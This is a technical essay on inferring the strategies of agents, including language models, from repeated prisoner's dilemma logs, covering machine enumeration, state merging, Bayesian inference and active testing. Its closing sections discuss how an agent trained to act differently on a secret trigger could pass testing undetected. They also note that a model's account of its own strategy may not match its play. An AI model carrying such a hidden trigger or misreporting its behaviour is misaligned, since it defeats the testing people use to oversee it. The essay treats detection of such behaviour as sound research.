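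In additional treatments, Romero and Rosokha let people write rules with longer memory. One participant's rule defected except after two consecutive rounds of DC, when it cooperated once. The rule is deterministic, but when they summarised its simulated play by the last round only, it appeared to cooperate about 31% of the time after DC.

### Searching every small machine

Instead of using a list, one can consider every machine up to some size. A machine with n states has 2n arrows, one for each combination of state and partner move, and each arrow can lead to any of the n states. With a fixed starting state and two possible actions in each state, this gives 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ labelled machines. Many of these behave identically, some because they differ only in how their states are numbered.

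| States | Labelled machines | Strategies that need exactly this many states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 24 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 1,028 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 56,014 |

The first two rows contain 26 strategies in all, the same 26 that the memory-one tables produce. An ordinary computer can run all the machines in the table through a 100-round log in seconds.

But we can't just keep the machine with the fewest mismatches, because a machine with enough states can reproduce any log perfectly, including the agent's mistakes. We also need to decide how many mismatches an extra state must remove to justify adding it.

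One way to choose the number of states is to give each size of machine the same prior probability and divide it equally among the strategies of that size. Each two-state strategy then gets 1/24 of the probability for its size, and each three-state strategy gets 1/1,028, which is about 43 times less. At a tremble rate of 0.05, removing one mismatch multiplies the likelihood by 19 and removing two multiplies it by 361, so a third state has to remove at least two mismatches to outweigh its lower prior. A fourth state also has to remove at least two, because each four-state strategy has a prior about 54 times lower than each three-state strategy. At a tremble rate of 0.2, each extra state has to remove at least three.

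Some methods penalise the number of machines. For each observed sequence of play, Warnick and Slonim (1999) built the smallest machine that reproduced it. This fits every player perfectly but can produce almost as many machines as players. Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, looked for a small set of machines that could account for a whole group. As Romero and Rosokha describe it, the method scores each set by how well it fits, minus a penalty that rises with the number of strategies in the set. Suppose the best single machine accounts for 70 games out of 100, the best pair for 78 and the best three for 80. If the penalty is five games per machine, the scores are 65, 68 and 65, so the method selects the pair.

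Engle-Warnick and Slonim applied their method to trust games, in which one player decides whether to hand over money and the other decides whether to return some of it. Almost all the strategies they inferred for each side were best responses to some strategy they inferred for the other. This is encouraging because a score based on fit does not favour sensible strategies. The evidence is still indirect, since they did not know which strategies people were using.

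### Testing on moves the search has not seen

Nay and Gilligan (2016), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models*, choose the number of states by cross-validation. They divide the training data into, say, ten parts, fit a machine to nine of them and test it on the tenth, repeating until each part has been the test part. They do this for each number of states and keep the number that predicts best. Extra states that only reproduce mistakes in the training data should not improve predictions on the held-out part.

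Nay and Gilligan search for machines with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates through selection and random changes. They write each machine as a string of bits. The program starts with 175 random strings and scores each one by how many moves it predicts. Better strings are more likely to become parents of the next generation, which the program creates by swapping segments between strings and occasionally flipping a bit. The top 5% survive unchanged. Two-state machines don't require a genetic algorithm. Each transition depends on both players' moves, so a two-state machine takes ten bits, and a program could try all 1,024 possible strings. There are over four million possible machines with three states and about 69 billion with four, so a search that doesn't try every machine becomes much more useful.

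Researchers fitted a two-state machine to 108,305 decisions people made in several prisoner's dilemma experiments, then tested it on another 27,083. It predicted 82% of these correctly, compared with 77% for tit-for-tat and 72% for grim trigger. Sixteen other strategies from the literature predicted between 46% and 77% correctly.

The winning machine, which Nay and Gilligan call "noisy grim", cooperates in the first round and after CC, and defects after everything else. It has the same memory-one table as grim trigger, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the two differ only if the agent departs from the rule. Unlike their ordinary grim trigger machine, noisy grim goes back to cooperating if both players happen to cooperate, and that one transition accounts for the whole ten-point difference between them.

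Nay and Gilligan compare the 82% accuracy with the 50% that random guessing would achieve, which is easy to beat. They do not report how often a machine that always predicts the more common move would be right. If always cooperate and always defect were both among the sixteen other strategies, that figure is at most 54%, because the two strategies' scores must add up to 100% and neither was below 46%.

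Nay and Gilligan also don't report a harder baseline, which is to predict that people will repeat their own last move. After the first round, this baseline differs from noisy grim only after CD, when it predicts cooperation and noisy grim predicts defection. In Romero and Rosokha's experiment, about 10% of moves in the last 20 games came after CD, and people choosing their moves directly in the first ten games cooperated about 35% of the time in that situation. At those rates, noisy grim would beat the baseline by 10% × (65% − 35%), or 3 percentage points. Nay and Gilligan used different data, so this is only a rough guide, but most of the 82% may come from people's tendency to repeat their last move.

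Nay and Gilligan also tested whether the search could recover a known strategy. They simulated tit-for-tat and grim trigger players over 4,000 rounds at various tremble rates. When neither player trembled, most of the fitted machines had at least two of the six relevant entries wrong. When both players trembled between 2.5% and 32.5% of the time, every fitted machine was correct. Trembles helped because, without them, two tit-for-tat players never show how they respond to a defection. Above 32.5%, the player's own trembles began to obscure the strategy.

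### Keeping many machines instead of one

A Bayesian method gives a probability for each machine, which is more informative than picking a single best machine when several fit about equally well. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004) jointly estimate the number of types of machine in a population, the number of states in each, the transitions between states and the probabilities of the actions. They allow only one numbering of the states and exclude unreachable states, so that the same strategy is not represented by many different machines. In their prisoner's dilemma data they found evidence of two types of strategy. Both types punished and rewarded the partner's behaviour, but the punishment was not harsh enough to sustain cooperation in equilibrium.

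Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou (2018), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in repeated games*, set no upper limit on the number of states. Their prior, based on a hierarchical Dirichlet process, favours arrows that the machine has already used. Suppose the machine is in state l and the partner has just made a particular move. The prior probability that the machine goes to state k next is

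(times it has gone from l to k after that move + α × βₖ) / (times it has left l after that move + α)

where βₖ is the overall popularity of state k and α controls how readily the machine tries something different. Some of the popularity is reserved for a state that does not exist yet. With α = 0.5, if the machine has gone from state 1 back to state 1 all nine times that the partner cooperated, and new states have a popularity of 0.1, the chance of creating a new state the next time is 0.05/9.5, or about 0.5%. Evidence from the agent's moves can overcome this reluctance, so the machine grows when the data call for it.

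Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use Gibbs sampling to estimate the resulting probabilities, because nobody can calculate them directly for infinitely many machines. The program starts by guessing the player's state in each round. It then goes through the rounds one at a time and redraws each state at random, giving more weight to states that fit the player's move and the states just before and after. After many passes, each complete assignment of states corresponds to a plausible machine. A machine that appears in 30% of the samples has an estimated probability of 30%.

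Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their method on simulated players that used tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, tit-for-two-tats and semi-grim against random opponents. With enough data, the method found the right machine without being given any of the four as a candidate, and it needed less data for the simpler machines. It often predicted the next move accurately before it had found the right machine. When they corrupted 20% of the moves, the method tended to add states to account for the noise.

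This last result should make us cautious about one of their findings on people. In a 23-round game between two people, most of the probability went to machines with three or more states, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people's strategies are more complex than current theory predicts. They may be right, but a simple strategy with many errors would also have shifted the estimate toward machines with more states.

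Their results for short games show how much the prior matters. They reanalysed 41 pairs from the 2011 experiments that had played for at least ten rounds. The most probable strategy was always defect when mutual cooperation paid little, and always cooperate became more probable as mutual cooperation paid more. They found little sign of tit-for-tat, although it and always defect had together accounted for more than 80% of play in the original SFEM analysis. Many of these pairs had cooperated throughout or defected throughout. Always cooperate fits an unbroken run of cooperation as well as tit-for-tat does, so a prior that favours fewer states makes it the more probable of the two. SFEM doesn't favour machines with fewer states, and it can use a player's other games, in which somebody may have defected.

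### Building a machine from the log itself

State merging starts with a machine that is much too big and shrinks it. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes the general method and provides a free Python implementation. The program first builds a tree with a node for every sequence of partner moves in the log and labels each node with what the agent did next. It then merges nodes whose recorded futures are compatible.

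For example, the first agent in the earlier table played C, C, D, C, D, D against a partner whose first five moves were C, D, C, D, D. The partner's sixth move doesn't help fit the machine, because the log ends before the agent can respond to it. With only one game, the tree has one branch.

| Node | Partner's moves so far | Agent's next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | C |
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | C, D | D |
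| 3 | C, D, C | C |
| 4 | C, D, C, D | D |
| 5 | C, D, C, D, D | D |

RPNI, a well-known state-merging algorithm, goes through the nodes in order and accepts the first merge that causes no contradiction:

1. Node 1 merges with node 0, since the agent cooperates at both. The merged state now leads back to itself when the partner cooperates.
2. Node 2 can't join them, because the agent defects there, so it becomes a second state.
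3. Node 3 joins the cooperating state. That state already has an arrow to node 2 for a defection by the partner, and node 3 has one to node 4. A deterministic machine can have only one such arrow, so nodes 2 and 4 must merge as well. The agent defects at both, so there is no contradiction.
4. Node 5 can't join the cooperating state, but it can join the defecting one.

The result is tit-for-tat. The log uses all four arrows of the two-state machine, so no other two-state strategy fits. But RPNI treats every recorded move as intended. If the agent had played D by mistake in round four, the log would have been C, C, D, D, D, D. Grim trigger plays the same moves against this partner, so RPNI would have returned grim trigger.

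Alergia is a state-merging algorithm for behaviour with random elements. It needs many games, so that it can compare how often the agent cooperates at different nodes. In its usual form, it treats the cooperation rates at two nodes as compatible if they differ by less than

√(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits to the nodes and α sets how strict the test is. The algorithm applies the same test to the nodes that follow. At α = 0.05, the permitted difference is 0.09 with 1,000 visits to each node, 0.27 with 100 visits, and 0.61 with 20. With 20 visits, then, Alergia could merge a state where the agent cooperates 90% of the time with one where it cooperates 30% of the time.

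In a repeated game, the number of examples of any given sequence of moves falls quickly with each round. If a partner chooses between two moves at random, any given sequence of five opening moves will appear in only about 3 games out of 100. Von Berg and Aichernig saw the effects of limited data when they gave a version of Alergia 200 sequences of 10 to 20 inputs to a faulty car alarm. It merged too many states and returned a model with one state too few. When they changed it to prefer the merges with the most evidence, the model was closer to the true structure but still had errors.

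They also sketch a version for deterministic systems with noisy records, which suits an agent that trembles. The user supplies an error rate. For each possible merge, the program counts the observations that would have to be errors and calculates the chance of at least that many. It rejects the merge if that chance is too small. On the same data, this version treated the alarm's fault as noise and recovered the correct model of an alarm without the fault. Treating an agent's occasional odd moves as noise is helpful if they are accidents, but misleading if they are part of its strategy.

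### How hard is it to find the smallest machine?

Some well-known results in computer science, including two by E. Mark Gold on different questions, seem to imply that fitting machines is hopeless.

In 1967, Gold studied whether a learner that receives more and more examples can eventually settle for good on the rule that defines a set of sequences. Gold proved that if the learner sees only sequences in the set, it cannot succeed for every rule in a class that includes all the finite sets and at least one infinite set. The sets that finite-state machines can define form such a class. But if the learner also finds out which sequences are not in the set, it can succeed for all finite-state machines, for example by going through them in order of size and keeping the first one that fits the examples so far.

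A log of a deterministic agent's play provides both positive and negative examples, because a C after some history also shows that the agent does not play D there. Gold's negative result therefore doesn't apply. His positive result requires every history to appear eventually, which would take many games, and it gives no way to tell when the learner has reached the right answer.

Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any machine with n states fits a given set of data. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always decide this correctly in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. In 1993, Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fitting machine whose number of states is within any fixed power of the minimum. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in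 1994 that even predicting a machine's answers slightly better than chance, whatever form the predictor takes, can be as hard as breaking widely used types of encryption.

RPNI always finds a machine that fits the log, and it can do so quickly because the machine is not guaranteed to be the smallest one. If the log contains the right histories, RPNI returns the correct machine. Otherwise, the machine may be larger than necessary, or wrong.

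All of these hardness results are about what happens as the number of states grows. With ten states there are about 10²³ labelled machines, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about three million years. With at most four states there are only about a million, and the time needed to check them all grows in proportion to the length of the log. This search can also return every machine that fits. For the six-round log above, it would find tit-for-tat and 16 three-state strategies that fit just as well.

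## When do different machines leave the same log?

The consistent set of a log is the set of candidate machines that could have produced it, so it depends on the candidates as well as the log. For the six-round log from which RPNI inferred tit-for-tat, the consistent set has 17 members if the candidates are all strategies with up to three states, but only one if they are the five machines in the table that the log came from.

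Some machines in the set may be different diagrams of the same strategy, such as tit-for-tat with and without a spare cooperating state. These duplicates are harmless because they respond the same way after every possible history. A program can merge them, and all the counts below are of strategies, not diagrams. Machines with different strategies must respond differently after some history. They can both stay in the set because the partner never made the moves that lead to that history, or because the game reached it too few times to show whether the agent has a fixed response or chooses at random.

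### Ten rounds of mutual cooperation

Suppose the agent and its partner have both cooperated for ten rounds. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and always-cooperate all fit this log. The partner then defects, cooperates and defects again, and the agent replies to each move in the following round.

| Agent's machine | Reply to D | Reply to C | Reply to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C |
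| Tit-for-tat | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | D | D | C |

Three moves are enough to tell these four machines apart, but another million rounds of mutual cooperation would not be. Each machine starts in a cooperating state and stays there as long as the partner cooperates, so those rounds would show only one of its transitions.

The same holds for larger machines. Against a partner who always cooperates, a machine with at most ten states visits every state it can reach within the first ten rounds. If it cooperates in all ten, it will keep cooperating for as long as the partner does. Further mutual cooperation can rule out only machines with eleven or more states, such as one that cooperates ten times and then defects.

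Other small machines fit besides the four familiar ones. One two-state machine punishes any defection with a single D and then cooperates again, whatever the partner does in the meantime. It gives the same three replies as tit-for-tat, and the two play differently only after the partner defects twice in a row. Of the 1,054 strategies with up to three states, 186 fit the ten rounds of mutual cooperation, and 31 still fit if the agent then replies D, C, D. The lenient–strict–punishing machine is among the 186. It replies C, C, D after ten rounds of cooperation but D, C, C after eleven.

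### How much depends on the partner

The next table shows ten-round games in which the agent always plays tit-for-tat and only the partner changes.

| Partner | Agent's moves | Strategies with up to two states that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger | C throughout | 5 |
| Always defect | C, then D throughout | 4 |
| Tit-for-tat, opening with D | C and D in turn | 4 |
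| Win-stay-lose-shift, opening with D | C, D, D, repeating | 2 |

Against a partner that chose each move by flipping a coin, tit-for-tat would use all four of its transitions in about 71% of ten-round games and 97% of twenty-round games. No other strategy with up to two states would fit the log of such a game.

Cooperative agents are especially hard to identify because they give a cooperative partner no reason to defect, so the log shows only mutual cooperation. Pairing a model with a copy of itself can make this more likely. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) paired commercial language models this way in ten-round games, and in more than a quarter of the records the agent cooperated in every round.

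Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how long a log we would need if nobody chose the partner's moves to be informative. They considered the 16 deterministic memory-one rules that remain when we ignore the opening move. An observer watches many pairs of players who all use the same rule, and each move goes wrong with a small probability ε. At ε = 0.01, their formulas give roughly these long-run frequencies.

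| Rule used by both players | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 96% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Always cooperate | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Grim trigger | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 97.5% |
| Always defect | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Tit-for-tat is easy to recognise because errors spread its play over all four outcomes. To tell win-stay-lose-shift from always cooperate, the observer has to see what players do after rare outcomes. This takes many more than 1/ε observations, where ε is the error rate, or many more than a hundred when ε is 0.01. Kim and colleagues found that with about 1/√ε observations, which is a thousand when ε is one in a million, the observer learned practically nothing about which rule was in use. Defectors can be just as hard to identify, since grim trigger and always defect both spend almost all their time in mutual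 defection. A rule is therefore hard to recognise when its play settles on one outcome, whichever outcome that is.

These are long-run frequencies, but a new game between two tit-for-tat players starts with mutual cooperation. At an error rate of 1%, the first error by either player takes 50 rounds on average, and 82% of ten-round games contain no errors. So in short games, tit-for-tat is no easier to recognise than the others.

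### What trembles reveal

Trembles help distinguish machines because they produce histories that the log would otherwise never contain. Suppose a partner that normally cooperates defects once by mistake, then cooperates again. Over the next two rounds, always cooperate plays C, C and tit-for-tat plays D, C. Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift both play D, D and go on defecting. These two differ only after a second mistake, when win-stay-lose-shift returns to cooperation and grim trigger keeps defecting.

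In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that lasted about eight rounds on average. In most treatments a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, and in two control treatments the error rate was 1/16 or zero. One advantage they give for adding errors is that more histories occur. The researchers could see both the intended and the actual moves. They also tested their estimation method on 60 simulated players with four games each, and the estimated strategy shares were consistent with the true ones.

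Even an error rate of 1/8 left some strategies indistinguishable. Fudenberg and colleagues left out a version of grim trigger that opens with D, because it differs from always defect only if the partner cooperates in the first round and the player also cooperates by mistake. That can happen in at most 1/8 × 7/8, or 11%, of games. Their main analysis used each person's last four games, so at least 63% of the people using either strategy would never have reached the situation where the two strategies act differently.

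Errors can also change the strategy that the researcher is trying to measure. In the noisy treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, people cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without errors. People who know that moves sometimes go wrong have a reason to excuse a first defection. An AI agent might react similarly if its instructions mention errors, and a machine fitted to its noisy games could then be too lenient to describe its play in games without errors.

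### States that a game reaches only once

Grim trigger can enter its punishing state only once per game. If the partner first defects in round 11 of a 1,000-round game, the agent defects in the last 989 rounds. Those rounds give no further information about the cooperating state, such as whether the agent would have punished a defection in round 500 or whether it ignores one defection in ten. They also don't prove that the punishment is permanent, even if the partner cooperates until the end. A machine that forgives after k cooperative moves in a row needs only k + 1 states, and the agent might be one that forgives after a thousand.

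A hundred ten-round games use the same number of rounds as one thousand-round game, but they let the researcher see the agent respond to a first defection a hundred times, at different points in the game. In their experiments with people, Engle-Warnick and Slonim chose games with an average of five rounds because they thought one or two rounds would not show how players react to each other, while in twenty or thirty rounds people might change strategy or make mistakes. They also set the chance of another round at 0.8, just above the 0.75 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium, so that cooperation would be possible but difficult and the moves would vary.

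People also carry what they learn from one game into the next, so a new game does not return them to their starting state. *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) studied people playing for 100 rounds and concluded that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture learning. A log of early play may therefore come from several strategies in succession, in which case no single machine would describe it.

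A language model starts every game from the same state if its weights and instructions are fixed and it keeps no memory between games. A researcher can then restart it and repeat the same partner moves as often as necessary. Restarts are also cheap. For Han and colleagues, 2,000 ten-round games cost between about $4 and $67 depending on the model, whereas the people in the noisy experiments earned an average of $22 each for about eleven games. But the model has to stay the same between games, and two of the six model names that Han and colleagues used carried no date, so the provider could in principle have changed the version behind them. Restarts also don't replace long games, because ten-round games can't show what the agent does after round ten, however many are played.

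### Telling a fixed choice from a random one

If an agent cooperates with probability 0.9 in some state, the chance that it cooperates on n visits in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 29 visits and below 1% at 44. We therefore need 29 visits without a defection to reject a cooperation rate of 0.9 in favour of 1.0 at the 5% level. A rate of 0.99 would still fit those visits well, and rejecting it at the same level takes 299 visits.

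If the agent never trembles, one defection rules out a cooperation rate of 1.0. If it does tremble, ruling out that rate takes many more observations. For example, it takes roughly 300 visits to distinguish an agent that always means to cooperate but slips 5% of the time from one that deliberately defects 10% of the time, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

The number of rounds can be far larger than the number of visits. Suppose we want to test whether an agent always forgives a single defection, and its partner defects only by accident, once in a hundred rounds. Collecting 29 defections would take about 2,900 rounds. If the agent's response might depend on whether this is the partner's first defection, each game gives only one visit, so we need at least 29 games.

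A simulation by Engle-Warnick and colleagues shows the problem of rare visits. Half of the simulated players followed grim trigger and half tit-for-tat, each making the prescribed move 85% of the time. Their partners chose at random, which produced the variety needed to reveal the strategies. When the method allowed for three types of machine, it assigned a probability of 59% to grim trigger's exact transitions and 6% to a version that leaves the punishing state if it happens to cooperate against a defecting partner. The simulated grim-trigger players cooperated only 15% of the time in that state, so the data contained little evidence of what happens next.

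Random choices and trembles also require a looser definition of the consistent set. If every move has some chance of being an error, any machine could have produced any log. A practical solution is to keep every machine whose likelihood is within a factor of, say, 20 of the best machine's. At a tremble rate of 5%, the set contains every machine with at most one more mismatch than the best, and at 20% it contains those with up to two more.

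### Reporting the set instead of one label

When a log fits several strategies, a researcher should report all of them, along with the list of candidates and how often play in the log followed each arrow. Han and colleagues come close to doing this. Their program compares each record with always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, and reports whether one, several or none of them fit exactly. They point out that unbroken mutual cooperation fits all of these except always defect, and that no method can separate those three. When a table requires a single label, though, they use a neural network trained on simulated players to choose among the strategies that fit. For unbroken mutual cooperation, that choice can depend only on how they built and trained the network, because all three strategies predict every move correctly.

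One diagram can describe a large set of machines that leave the same log. Engle-Warnick and colleagues summarised one type of human player as a two-state machine with eight arrows, one for each state and outcome. They filled in four arrows and marked the other four as open. The diagram can be completed in 16 ways, one of which has tit-for-tat's arrows. Each of these 16 machines had a probability between 3.0% and 3.3%, and together they accounted for about half of the total probability. Reporting only the most probable machine would have given readers a complete diagram with a 3.3% chance of being right.

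Considering every machine that fits the log, rather than choosing one, can change a partner's best strategy. In the model that Kim and colleagues studied, an observer who sees almost nothing but defection can't distinguish always defect from grim trigger and one other rule. If the three are equally likely and cooperating costs less than about 48% of the benefit it gives the other player, the observer's best choice is win-stay-lose-shift. An observer who had settled on always defect as the explanation would defect. Defecting scores better if that explanation is right, so the advantage of considering all three rules depends on how likely the other two are.

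Choosing the smallest machine that fits the log prevents the fitted machine from growing extra states to reproduce accidents. But when the log lacks the histories that would separate the candidates, choosing the smallest one means assuming what the agent would have done. The smallest machine also always leaves out any state that no partner has triggered.

Choosing the machine with the fewest states often leaves more than one candidate. If an agent punishes one defection and the game then ends, four two-state strategies fit the log, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The number of states also depends on how we draw the machines. If we put actions on the arrows rather than in the states, tit-for-tat has as few states as always cooperate.

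Preferring simpler machines would be better justified if agents used simpler strategies more often, but whether they do has to be measured. In the original analysis of the 2011 experiments, for example, tit-for-tat was one of the two main strategies, even though always cooperate has fewer states. We also have no particular reason to expect language models to favor strategies with fewer states, since their training text contains many descriptions of tit-for-tat.

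After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the smallest machine that fits the log is "always cooperate", and a partner that believed the agent was using it would defect from then on. If the agent is actually playing grim trigger and the discount factor is 0.9, the partner will earn a discounted total of 14 points from its first defection onward, instead of the 30 it would have earned by continuing to cooperate.

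## How much more can be learned by choosing what the agent faces?

A researcher who controls the partner can choose informative moves instead of waiting for them to appear in a log. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, three chosen moves (D, C, D) were enough to tell four familiar machines apart. Computer scientists call this active learning, whereas state merging is passive learning because it works from a fixed log. They have worked out in some detail how much active learning can reveal when the agent really is a finite-state machine.

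### Moore's sealed boxes

Edward Moore, after whom the Moore machine is named, started the subject in 1956 with a paper of thought experiments in which an experimenter feeds inputs to a machine in a sealed box and watches the outputs. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) describes the two problems Moore posed. One is to work out the diagram of an unknown machine, and the other is to check whether the machine in the box matches a known diagram.

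Brute force solves the first problem if we know that the machine has at most n states. Two non-equivalent machines of that size always respond differently to some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs, so trying every sequence of that length identifies the machine up to equivalence. In a repeated game, 2n − 1 rounds are enough, and the partner's move in the last round makes no difference. Identifying an agent with at most two states therefore takes only four games of three rounds, in which the partner opens with CC, CD, DC and DD, one pair per game. For an agent with up to ten states, the same method takes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 games of 19 rounds.

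### Filling in a table

In 1987 Dana Angluin published an algorithm, L\*, that usually needs far fewer games because it uses the agent's responses so far to decide what to try next. It keeps a table in which each row is a sequence of partner moves, called a prefix, and each column is a further sequence, called a suffix, that the partner plays after the prefix. Each cell records what the agent does next. If two rows have the same entries, L\* assumes their prefixes lead to the same state until later evidence shows otherwise.

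Suppose the agent plays grim trigger. The first column is the empty suffix, so each entry is simply the agent's move after the prefix.

| Prefix | Agent's next move |
|---|---|
| none | C |
| C | C |
| D | D |
| D, C | D |
| D, D | D |

1. L\* starts with the empty prefix. The agent cooperates, which gives the first state.
2. It tries each partner move from there. After C the agent cooperates, so that arrow leads back to the first state. After D the agent defects, which matches no existing row, so D becomes a second state.
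3. It tries each partner move from the second state. The agent defects both times, so both arrows lead back to the second state.
4. Every arrow now has a destination, and L\* proposes the finished machine, which is grim trigger.

Three games are enough to fill the table, because each game also shows the agent's responses along the way. If the agent had been playing tit-for-tat, only the fourth row would have been different.

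Suffixes become necessary when two states play the same action. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, cooperates at the start, after C and after D. These three rows are identical, so L\* proposes a machine that always cooperates. Someone must then supply a counterexample, such as the sequence D, D, after which the agent defects. L\* adds that sequence and its prefixes to the table. The rows for the empty prefix and D both contain C, but one more defection leads to C from the first and to D from the second, so they cannot be the same state. L\* therefore adds the suffix D as a column.

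| Prefix | No suffix | Suffix D |
|---|---|---|
| none | C | C |
| D | C | D |
| D, D | D | D |
| C | C | C |
| D, C | C | C |
| D, D, C | C | C |
| D, D, D | D | D |

The first three rows are now all different, and each of the other four matches one of them, so the rows define the correct three-state machine. Four games of three to five rounds are enough to fill in every entry.

### Two kinds of question

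L\* uses two kinds of query. A membership query is about what the agent does after a given sequence of partner moves, and we can answer it by playing the sequence. An equivalence query is about whether a proposed machine is right, and if it isn't, the answer must include a sequence on which the machine fails. In the theory, a teacher who knows the agent's actual machine answers both.

With such a teacher, learning is cheap. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, gives a computer-checked bound for L#, a more recent algorithm of the same family. For a machine with n states and k possible inputs, it needs at most

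(k + 1) × n × (n + 1) + (n + 1) × ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

queries, where m is the length of the teacher's longest counterexample and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With ten states, two partner moves and counterexamples of up to 20 moves, that is 386 queries, compared with the 262,144 games that brute force takes.

Efficient learning depends heavily on the counterexamples. Wissmann also proves that if the teacher only says yes or no to a proposed machine, no algorithm can always succeed with a polynomial number of queries. With a real agent, the researcher doesn't get even a reliable yes or no. We can ask a language model whether it is playing tit-for-tat, but its answer is just another output and may not match how it plays. The researcher has to look for counterexamples by playing more games.

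### Testing a proposed machine

No finite set of games can confirm a machine without further assumptions, but if we assume that the agent has at most k more states than the proposed machine, a finite set is enough. M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow found one independently in the 1970s, and their construction is known as the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe its tests as all the sequences made by joining

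- a sequence that takes the proposed machine to one of its states,
- any sequence of up to k + 1 moves,
- and a sequence from a set that tells every pair of the machine's states apart.

If the agent responds to every test as the proposed machine would, the two are equivalent.

For grim trigger, the third part can be empty because the two states already play different actions. In each test, the partner either defects once or skips this step, then plays one of the possible sequences of k + 1 moves. Leaving out tests that are the beginning of longer ones, this takes 3 × 2ᵏ games.

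| Most states the agent could have | Games needed to confirm grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 |
| 10 | 768 |
| 20 | 786,432 |

The three games in the first row are the same three that filled the L\* table. At the prices Han and colleagues paid for ten-round games with commercial language models, 768 games would cost between $1.50 and $26. The last row would cost at least a thousand times as much, because it has more games and they are longer.

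In general, let l be the number of states in the proposed machine, n the most the agent could have, and p the number of possible partner moves. Peled and colleagues give the total number of moves in the tests as O(l² × n × p^(n − l + 1)), meaning at most a constant times that expression. There are l states to reach, at most about l ways of telling them apart, and p^(n − l + 1) sequences of the greatest length in the middle. Each test is roughly n moves long. The total number of moves is polynomial in the size of the proposed machine but exponential in the number of extra states, so the difficulty comes from states the agent might have beyond those in the proposed machine.

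An agent might cooperate until its partner has made one particular run of 20 moves, and then defect forever. It needs 21 states, 20 to track how much of the run the partner has completed and one for defecting. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible runs. A partner that plays 10,000 random rounds has only about a 1% chance of producing the right one, so the log will almost certainly show only cooperation, exactly as if the agent always cooperated. The partner needs roughly 730,000 random rounds for a 50% chance. Even a partner that never repeats a run needs more than a million rounds to include them all.

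Moore had already described machines like this, known as combination locks. Peled and colleagues use them to prove that better-designed experiments cannot avoid the exponential amount of testing. If the tests leave out even one combination, a machine with that combination would respond to them exactly like a machine with no lock. Someone who knew the combination could reveal the lock in a single game, so finding a counterexample can be far harder than checking one.

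### What would make testing easier

Most machines are not combination locks. Peled and colleagues show that for almost all machines whose arrows and outputs are drawn at random, a much shorter, polynomial search finds any error, because short sequences reach every reachable state and distinguish every pair of states. This is reassuring about complexity that arises by accident, but an AI agent's strategy is not drawn at random. Someone who trains an agent to change its behaviour on a secret signal is deliberately building a combination lock.

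Knowing how the agent works can supply the missing bound on the number of states. If the program running a deterministic agent shows it only the last two rounds and no round number, the agent has at most 21 states, 16 for the possible outcomes of two rounds and five for the start of the game, when fewer than two rounds have been played. Because it sees only two rounds at a time, such an agent could not recognise a run of 20 moves. For an agent that sees the whole history, we would need other evidence about what it keeps track of. Looking inside the network might provide that evidence.

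A small bound on the number of states is often hard to justify. As Vaandrager and Melse (2024) note in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double the count. Frederick Hennie raised this problem in 1964, when he wrote that testing for many extra states was not yet practical. Vaandrager and Melse replace the bound on the number of states with the assumption that the partner can reach every state of the agent by making one of a few known sequences of moves and then at most k arbitrary ones. They prove that the W-method and several related methods already work under this assumption.

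This assumption makes the same tests much more informative. The 768 games that rule out every alternative to grim trigger with up to ten states also rule out any alternative whose states all lie within eight moves of the start or of an opening defection. Such an agent could have as many as 767 states. The 20-move lock doesn't meet the assumption, because its final state is too far away.

We can also test whether a machine is probably close to correct, which is a weaker requirement than equivalence. *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a review of learning-based testing (Rahman and Eisty, 2025), describes this approach as approximate testing, which needs only a finite sample. If a machine predicts every move in 299 games drawn at random from the situations the agent will face, we can reject at the 5% level the possibility that it mispredicts a move in 1% or more of such games. When L\* proposes several machines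 in turn, each one needs its own test, with somewhat more games because every test adds a chance of accepting an inaccurate machine.

The 20-move lock could easily pass this test, but it would then rarely matter, because games like those in the sample would rarely open it. The guarantee fails if future partners behave differently from the sampled ones, as a partner trying to exploit the agent has good reason to do. Approximate testing therefore supports a forecast of ordinary play well, but it is only weak evidence that the agent never defects first.

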